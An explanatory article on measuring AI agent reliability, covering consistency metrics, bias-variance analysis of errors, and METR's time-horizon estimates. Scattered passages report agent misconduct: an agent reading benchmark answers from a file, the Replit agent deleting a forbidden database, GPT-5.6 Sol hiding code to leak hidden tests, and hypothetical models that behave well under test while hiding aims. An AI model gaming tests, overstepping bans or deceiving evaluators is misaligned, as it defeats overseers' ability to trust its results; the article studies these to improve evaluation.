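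The safety score alone has the same weakness, since the agent just described would get 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The severity scoring is also lenient. The judge's instructions class a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers' conversion treats that range as medium and halves its weight. An operator should therefore look at the individual violations before relying on the combined figure.

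### Two agents that each solve 60 percent

Suppose agent A always solves the same 6 of 10 tasks and always fails the other 4, while agent B has a 60 percent chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.078 |
| True outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Expected estimate from five runs | 1 | 0.232 |

B's pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, because it misses a task only if all five attempts fail. Its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, because all five attempts must succeed. B therefore suits a programmer who can choose among five attempts, while A suits an operator who needs an agent to work unattended.

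Outcome consistency clearly separates the two agents, but it is meaningful only alongside a success rate, because an agent that always fails also scores 1. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9 percent of the questions correctly and scored 0.84 on outcome consistency, tied for the highest of the 15 agents. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8 percent correctly and scored 0.60.

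The last row of the table shows another limit. With few runs, chance pushes the observed success rate away from the true one, and for an erratic agent this usually makes the results look more uniform than they are. If the true rate is $p$ and each task gets $K$ independent runs, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p - 1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

For agent B the second term adds 0.192 to the true value of 0.04. With 20 runs the expected score would be 0.088, and with two runs it would be 0.52. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare scores based on different numbers of runs.

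The formula has also changed. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page, an earlier version overcounted the spread, so every task with a mixed result scored zero. The metric was then just the share of tasks with unanimous results, and agent B would have averaged 0.088 on it with five runs. Four outside readers spotted the mistake. The researchers say the corrected version is meant to describe the runs they observed and has no bias for that purpose, but the bias matters to an operator, who cares about future runs.

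Small samples can also make pass^k misleading. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2 percent, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. If the true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. The formula is correct on average over many samples, but an estimate from ten runs of one task can be far off. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for confidence intervals on such estimates and separates variation between attempts from differences between tasks.

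### Results for 15 models

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the period. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 80.0 percent for the most accurate agent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

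Before producing these final results, the researchers blocked three ways the agent could find GAIA's answers, including a file in a folder it could open. An agent that looks up the answers will seem consistent as well as accurate.

Outcome consistency remained low. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, which implies that between 42 and 63 percent of the questions had both successes and failures over five runs, depending on how the runs split between the two. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

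Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's were among the best calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent scored 0.57 and random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. Such an agent can estimate how many of its answers are right but can't tell which ones are wrong.

Agents were still sensitive to wording. On GAIA, the ratio for paraphrased questions ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so at the low end agents lost about a third of their successes when the same questions were asked more casually. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, possibly because its tools allow only a few courses of action, so a slight misreading often leads to the same call. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search. Scores for handling faults were near the maximum, with 14 of the 15 agents at 0.95 or above on GAIA.

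Rule violations became much rarer. On τ-bench, the judge found at least one violation in about 64 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's runs (Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page) and about 6 percent of GPT-5.5's (Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page). But GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, between medium and high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all models.

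Rabanser and colleagues also argue that metrics like these could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, for instance by measuring whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deleting the database when someone reworded it. This is plausible, but they made the argument in hindsight and did not run the tests on Replit's agent.

### What the fault and paraphrase tests leave out

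The near-perfect fault scores look like good news for operators, but the test is milder than the probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before returning an error, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

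of calls, or about one in 48. An agent that makes ten calls has only about a 19 percent chance of encountering even one. The scores therefore say little about how well the models themselves recover from errors.

Nine out of ten of the injected faults are also explicit errors. A tool that returns an old price in the normal format gives no such warning. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) describes a testing tool that covers both kinds of fault. It records an agent's real tool calls, replays them, and changes one response, so a developer can apply a fix and rerun the agent against exactly the same fault. Across 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, meaning the agent confidently used incorrect data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success after timeouts from as little as 30 percent to 100 percent. With stale data, that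 agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whatever fix the developer applied. Retries would not be expected to help with stale data, because a repeated request returns the same outdated price.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that injecting faults with a fixed probability per step makes longer tasks more likely to have one. At 0.2 per step, a five-step task has a 67 percent chance of at least one fault. The paper uses the same set of random seeds for every method it compares, so that none gets an easier series of faults by luck.

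The paraphrase test depends on every rewrite keeping the original meaning and difficulty, but Rabanser and colleagues describe filtering out only formatting debris and very short texts. In one of their examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Other rewrites could lose a detail and make a task harder, and the test would then count the resulting failures against the agent.

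The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes.

In real use, disturbances also occur together, as when a customer writes carelessly while a booking system is timing out. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore combines several levels of rewording with several levels of faults. Its heavier rewording adds distracting details and corrections in the middle of a task. But it runs each combination only twice, on models from 2024 and early 2025, so its design is now more useful than its results.

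### How far the scores generalize

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, and its consistency on a third kind of task could fall outside that range. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so each score describes a model and scaffold together rather than the model alone. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers, found that one scaffold accounted for most of the cases where an agent reported the wrong measure, and another for most of the timeouts.

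The researchers note that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings people use. Most of the older models ran at zero, but several recent ones are reasoning models, which ran at their providers' defaults. That difference could explain some of the newer models' inconsistency, in which case the study understates progress on consistency.

Averaging the dimensions is also a choice that affects the headline result. Robustness is high for nearly every agent, so a third of the overall score varies little between them. The first and last agents on the tracker are about 0.18 apart, and roughly three quarters of that gap comes from predictability, which is 0.84 for the first and 0.43 for the last.

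Predictability depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100 percent confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so it can raise that score just by solving more tasks. This weakens the claim that the metrics are independent of capability. It also means that some of the measured gain in reliability may be a gain in accuracy.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses most of these metrics but does not combine them. It calls for a minimum acceptable result on each one, set before testing starts. This is better because a bank can't offset frequent rule violations with good handling of timeouts.

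Some variation is harmless or even welcome. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and a customer who gets the right refund isn't affected if the agent does two lookups in reverse order. Rabanser and colleagues reply that operators can leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose. This objection applies mostly to trajectory consistency. Outcome consistency depends only on whether each result passes, so an agent could write a different slogan on every run and still score 1 if every slogan met the client's requirements. An auditor may have good reason to want the same steps every time, though.

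Reliability engineers raise a more basic difficulty. They define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability requires a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. A reliability score of 0.87 isn't a probability of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and present their metrics as a working measure for a field that has not yet agreed on what counts as a failure or what conditions agents will face.

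### Repeated runs on newer models

The tracker has no agent newer than May 2026. Other groups have since repeated tasks on newer models, but they replicated only parts of the procedure.

The largest study, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated user reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, so one run can't affect the next. Software then checks for wrong, missing or extra changes.

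Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5 percent, and a pass^20 of 47.5 percent. If every attempt had an independent 66.5 percent chance of success, like agent B with slightly better odds, its pass^20 would be about 0.03 percent. Most of its successes were therefore on tasks it solved every time, so it is much closer to agent A. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 51.7 percent but a pass^20 of only 10.9 percent. It solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once, so on more than three quarters of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The gap between the two models is about 15 points on pass@1 and 37 points on pass^20.

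*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a similar spread on 50 tasks that it repeated with several models. Results varied on 18 percent of the tasks for a GPT Sol model and 46 percent for Claude Sonnet. When a recorded success changed on repetition, the new score was lower, while recorded failures tended to improve. We would expect this pattern if luck contributes to single runs, and it means that an agent chosen for its best recorded result will usually do worse than that result later.

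Average scores vary much less between repeats than results on individual tasks do. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), three full repeats with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave average scores with a standard deviation of at most 4.3 points. This small spread makes comparisons between models more trustworthy, but it is weak evidence that either model is consistent on individual tasks. For example, Agent B's average over 100 tasks would typically vary by only about 5 points between repeats, although each of its results is nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss.

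When two agents have similar scores, even comparing their averages requires repeated runs. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. The evaluators ran two more rounds to see whether that order would hold.

None of these studies repeats the combination of paraphrases, altered formats, confidence ratings and safety judgments on models released since mid-2026. They confirm that newer models are still inconsistent across runs, but they do not confirm that these models are still sensitive to wording.

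### Whether capability will make reliability redundant

An agent that solves every task on every attempt is automatically consistent, so one could argue that developers should simply build more capable models. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic work. But accuracy close to perfect still guarantees a good deal of consistency, though accuracy in the middle of the range guarantees little. Over a set of tasks with an average success rate of $a$, true outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.04 (agent B's score) at 60 percent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent.

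*Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives some support to both sides. It applied four of the metrics to five agents built on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, in both its results and its use of tokens. But high accuracy did not produce useful confidence ratings. The agents' average stated confidence was only 32.1 percent, although 93 percent of their runs succeeded, so an operator who sent every low-confidence answer to a person for checking would have wasted most of that person's time.

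Small failure rates also add up when an agent repeats a task many times. If an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time on every task, its pass^20 is about 82 percent, so it will fail at least once in 20 attempts on nearly one task in five.

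## Telling random failures from systematic ones

When an agent fails a task, the easiest remedy is to run it again, or several times and take the most common answer. This can work if the failure was random, meaning it came from variation between attempts. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the failure is systematic, and someone has to change the model, the instructions or the tools. Pass rates and outcome consistency only partly separate the two, because they show whether each run failed but not whether failed runs went wrong in the same way.

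In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error is random and how much is systematic. They used the bias-variance decomposition, a standard tool from statistics. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic.

### Bias and variance on a four-option question

The method needs many attempts at each question. Bias is the distance between the average of those attempts and the correct answer, and variance is the spread of the attempts around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

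$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

For a multiple-choice question, one way to measure the error is a form of the Brier score that covers every option. The correct answer becomes a list $y$ with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others, and each attempt becomes a similar list $f$. If $\hat f$ is the average over all attempts, then

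$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f\|^2 = \|y - \hat f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - f\|^2$$

where the first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. A model that always picks B is off by 1 on A and by 1 on B, so its squared bias is 2 and its variance is 0. A model that picks each option 25 percent of the time has a squared bias of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 and a variance of 0.75. A model that picks A 70 percent of the time and each other option 10 percent of the time has a squared bias of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 and a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.48.

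| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 70%, each other option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Right 70%, one wrong option 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The measure's name can mislead, because a high score means that the average of the attempts is fairly close to the right answer relative to how often they miss it. The guesser is about as erratic as possible, but it scores lower than the model that is usually right. The model in the last row scores 0.7 even though it makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

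### Unit tests in place of options

Code repairs aren't chosen from a list of answers, so Hägele and colleagues represent each SWE-bench run by its unit-test results, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They ran each agent 30 times on the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If a test passes in a fraction $q$ of the runs, its error is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. They average each of these over a problem's tests to get the values for that problem.

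If a problem has two tests, one that fails on every run and one that passes on half of them, the squared bias is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, the variance is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, and the error-incoherence is 0.125/(0.625 + 0.125), or about 0.17. In this form, the ratio is the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another, so here about one failed test in six would pass on a second run.

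Two runs with completely different code count as the same error if they fail the same tests. When a faulty test rejects every correct repair, the resulting failures also count as bias in the agent, because the method relies on the tests being correct. OpenAI's audit found many such tests in this benchmark, so part of the measured bias comes from the tests.

### Longer attempts and larger models

The study covers Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Besides working on SWE-bench tasks, the models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), and questions about an AI's attitudes, such as its willingness to be switched off. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took three answers per set, for 30 samples per question. The main results use a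 version of the decomposition based on cross-entropy, another measure of error, and the Brier version gave the same pattern. About 30 samples were enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily for a single question, so a tester who cares about one critical task needs more runs of it.

Error-incoherence rose with length, measured in reasoning tokens or agent actions, on every task and for every model. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. A commenter on RobertM's critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, called it trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But making more mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. In the table above, that share falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as the failure rate rises from 30 to 75 percent.

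Difficulty could still explain the trend. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. This rules out the simplest explanation, that long attempts are just attempts at hard questions, but it doesn't show that thinking longer makes a model erratic. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. In that case the pattern would come from the questions, not the models.

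Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. When the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model reasoned about them, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on the easy groups and more incoherent on the hardest. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. Incoherence on the hardest group also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

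*The Hot Mess of AI* also reports on small models, with up to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. RobertM objects that the abstract emphasizes cases where incoherence rises with size, although it stayed flat or fell in most of the experiments. A co-author replied, in a comment on *Anthropic’s hot mess paper overstates its case*, that two of three settings show a robust increase. Those two are the small imitation models and a survey in which people ranked animals, machines and institutions by intelligence and by coherence. Neither tests a large language model, so the mixed result from the third setting is the one that matters for agents.

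A larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was small compared with the gap between naturally long and short attempts. A developer who raises the budget can therefore expect more correct answers, but little change in how consistent the remaining errors are.

An agent's errors can also vary for several reasons. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes agents that lose track of information they read earlier, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have the information but weigh it wrongly. It proposes replaying a failed run with the crucial fact repeated just before the decision. If the agent now acts correctly, it had lost the fact. If not, the tester can give the agent an explicit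 way to ask for more information. If it still fails after both changes, it weighed the information wrongly. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the incoherence in long runs, but nobody has yet reported running the test. The test would also be useful for systematic failures, such as goal drift in the same direction on every run.

### What more attempts can repair

To test resampling directly, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that is right 70 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, averaging over groups of 16 would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.03 and leave the squared bias at 0.12.

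A majority vote works differently, because it keeps only the most common answer. Suppose an agent must decide whether to approve a refund. If each attempt is right 70 percent of the time, a vote among five independent attempts is right 84 percent of the time. If each attempt is right 40 percent of the time, the vote is worse than a single attempt, at 32 percent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this "backfire" and reports that voting over 64 samples hurt small models on most of the GPQA problems. Two methods that take little compute to predict which problems to vote on did not prevent it.

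If a reliable check can pick out the right answer, the relevant figure is pass@5, which is 92 percent for a task the agent solves on 40 percent of attempts. Neither voting nor checking helps with a task the agent never solves. Qwen3.8-27B never solved 10.6 percent of Li and colleagues' business tasks, and these tasks account for about 22 percent of its failed attempts. The rest of its failures were on tasks it solved at least once.

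Without a check, operators often treat agreement between attempts as a sign that the answer is right. A systematic mistake also produces agreement, a situation that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls wrong consensus. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, expresses the cost of shared errors as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

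Here $N$ is the number of attempts and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more attempts can never raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. According to the paper, it did not help to give each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote may have done worse partly because it counted weak models equally with strong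 ones. Still, an error that all models share won't show up as disagreement between them.

Reasoning can make this problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This need not contradict the length finding, because the two studies measure different things. In the last two rows of the table, two wrong answers match a third of the time for the first model and always for the second, yet error-incoherence differs by only 0.1. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts by models that were already reasoning, rather than turning reasoning on and off. A tester who plans to rely on voting should check whether the wrong answers match, since the combined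 ratio barely reflects this.

Averaging over repeated attempts is harder for agents because their actions change things. A shop's agent can't issue a refund five times and then choose the best attempt, and Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical where actions are irreversible. The agent could instead propose an action several times and carry it out only if the proposals agree, although this wouldn't catch a systematic mistake repeated in every proposal.

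### From benchmark errors to future risks

Hägele and colleagues argue that if errors grow more incoherent as tasks get longer, future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They would therefore put relatively more effort into preventing reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its training objective, and less into restraining a model that perfectly optimizes the wrong goal.

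RobertM replies that variance's share of the error is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has a very high error-incoherence, although it almost never fails. The author who answered him agreed that the measure leaves out the overall error rate, but argued that such a model would be in a much better position because any wrong goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. That argument is reasonable for the measured errors. For an operator, though, a fall in squared bias from 0.2 to 0.01 and in variance from 0.2 to 0.04 is an improvement, even though variance's share of the error rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

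The two sides disagree most about deception. RobertM argues that the framework assumes there are no models that behave well under test while planning something else. The author replies that such a model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which is bias by definition. That is true once the model acts on its plan in a scored run. If it behaves well in every test, its hidden aim adds nothing to the measured bias, and the remaining errors could all be random. We therefore can't determine from these measurements how likely such a model is.

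Bias also depends on the target it is measured against. Hägele and colleagues divide it into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible on their tasks, but expect it to dominate where developers specify objectives badly. Their evidence for accident-like failures thus comes from tasks where one important source of systematic failure was largely absent.

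An agent with a constant aim can show variance if it pursues that aim by different means. One commenter gives the example of games in which the best strategy is to randomize. A less benign example would be a booking agent that always steers customers away from the cheapest suitable ticket and picks one of three more expensive tickets at random. If its choice is scored as a four-option question, the squared bias is 1.33 and the variance is 0.67, so a third of the error counts as incoherent. If the grader records only whether the customer overpaid, the same behavior has no variance. Before interpreting a high incoherent share of error, a tester should ask whether the scored outcome would reveal the aim that matters.

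The authors accepted part of the criticism. In an early reply, they said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, since the study did not examine whether errors within a single run fit together. They revised the blog post, and one of them apologized for its hasty writing. He still defended the inference, arguing that measured trends predict how future systems will behave better than thought experiments do. The trend with length is consistent enough to take seriously, but there is no consistent trend with model size to extrapolate.

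The models in the study also date from the summer of 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Its pass@1 of 66.5 percent and pass^20 of 47.5 percent imply an average success rate of about 36 percent on the tasks it didn't solve every time. With pass-or-fail grading, its error-incoherence can't be higher than that, so at least 64 percent of its error was systematic, and most of its failed runs would probably have failed again on a second attempt. Some of the systematic error may come from faulty tasks, and the figure doesn't show whether the systematic share would rise on longer tasks.

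## What changes as runs get longer

An agent needs about ten steps to process a refund, but it may need hundreds to port a large program and thousands to run a shop, and it can go wrong at any of them. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger share of the error is random in longer attempts, but an operator will first want to know how fast the chance of success falls with each added step.

### How errors compound

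The simplest model treats the steps as independent. If each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and a single error ruins the run, the chance of completing $T$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\epsilon)^T$$

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes a 69-step run about half the time and a 100-step run only 37 percent of the time. To complete 100-step runs 99 percent of the time, it could get only one step in 10,000 wrong.

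Real errors are not independent. For a given average error rate, correlated errors bunch together in fewer runs and leave more runs without any. Suppose half of an agent's runs are free of errors and in the other half it gets 2 percent of steps wrong. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it completes 57 percent of 100-step runs, compared with 37 percent if its errors were independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that correlation makes long runs fail even more often, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, but their formula for the effect has the wrong sign.

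Confusion harms long runs by keeping the agent from recovering from its errors. The formula assumes that any error makes the run fail, but a coding agent can run the tests, see a failure and fix the bug. If it repairs nine out of ten errors in time, its effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and it completes 90 percent of 100-step runs. A false belief that stays in the context can prevent these repairs, because the agent relies on the same belief when it looks for the cause of an error.

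### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, because two agents may take very different numbers of steps to do the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In a common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

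$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the time at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The horizon doesn't cover all two-hour jobs, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can grade them. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than employees who know the code. Long tasks have to be single pieces of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

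### From half the time to four times in five

Few operators would accept an agent that fails half the time, so the 80 percent horizon is closer to what they need. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one horizon to the other. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive material, with the 50 percent horizon as its half-life:

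$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}, \qquad \frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32$$

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon.

One reason for such a gap is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest, with a constant failure rate within each group. Over the whole set, its 50 percent horizon is about three hours and its 80 percent horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Overall success soon falls below 80 percent because the agent fails many of the hard tasks, but it stays near half for much longer because the agent still completes most of the easy ones.

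METR's data show this kind of mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved roughly a third on every attempt, failed roughly a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival times in which the failure rate can rise or fall. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

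$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The values of $k$ for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which implies an 80 percent horizon of 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be about 44 minutes, well above the reported 27 minutes. Ord had expected this model to have an unusually low $k$, was puzzled when it did not, and suspects noise in the data.

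A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more dependable during a run, because the mixture of easy and hard tasks described above would also produce a falling rate. The data show whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, but not when they went wrong.

The choice of curve matters even more to an operator who needs 99 percent reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ implies less than 40 seconds. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times longer. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

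### The limits of METR's measurements

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that it rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it solves, and this model solved some of the hardest available tasks.

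METR put the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but calls all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Across METR's ways of handling these runs, the horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of what the model can do. It also says the prompts in its scaffold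 may affect how often a model cheats.

METR has since relied less on a single number. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated evidence on tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

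An operator should therefore be careful about applying a horizon from coding tasks to work whose quality is hard to check. The horizon also leaves out much of what happens during a failed run, such as how far the agent got and whether it detected that it was failing.

### Success by length and type of task

Khanal and colleagues tried to measure some of this with 396 tasks, divided into four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each group has 33 tasks each in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

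In a trial run, three models on free services reached their daily usage limits after finishing the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15 percent. The researchers then switched to paid services, and they recommend reporting the share of planned runs that finish without a technical failure.

The first of their four metrics, the reliability decay curve, plots pass^k against task length. Their main results use pass@1, which averaged 76.3 percent across the ten models on the shortest tasks and 59.8, 50.5 and 52.1 percent on the three longer groups. Models that scored about the same on short tasks could differ widely on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each solved about 75 percent of the shortest tasks, but Llama solved 54.5 percent of the longest and Qwen3 solved 34.3 percent.

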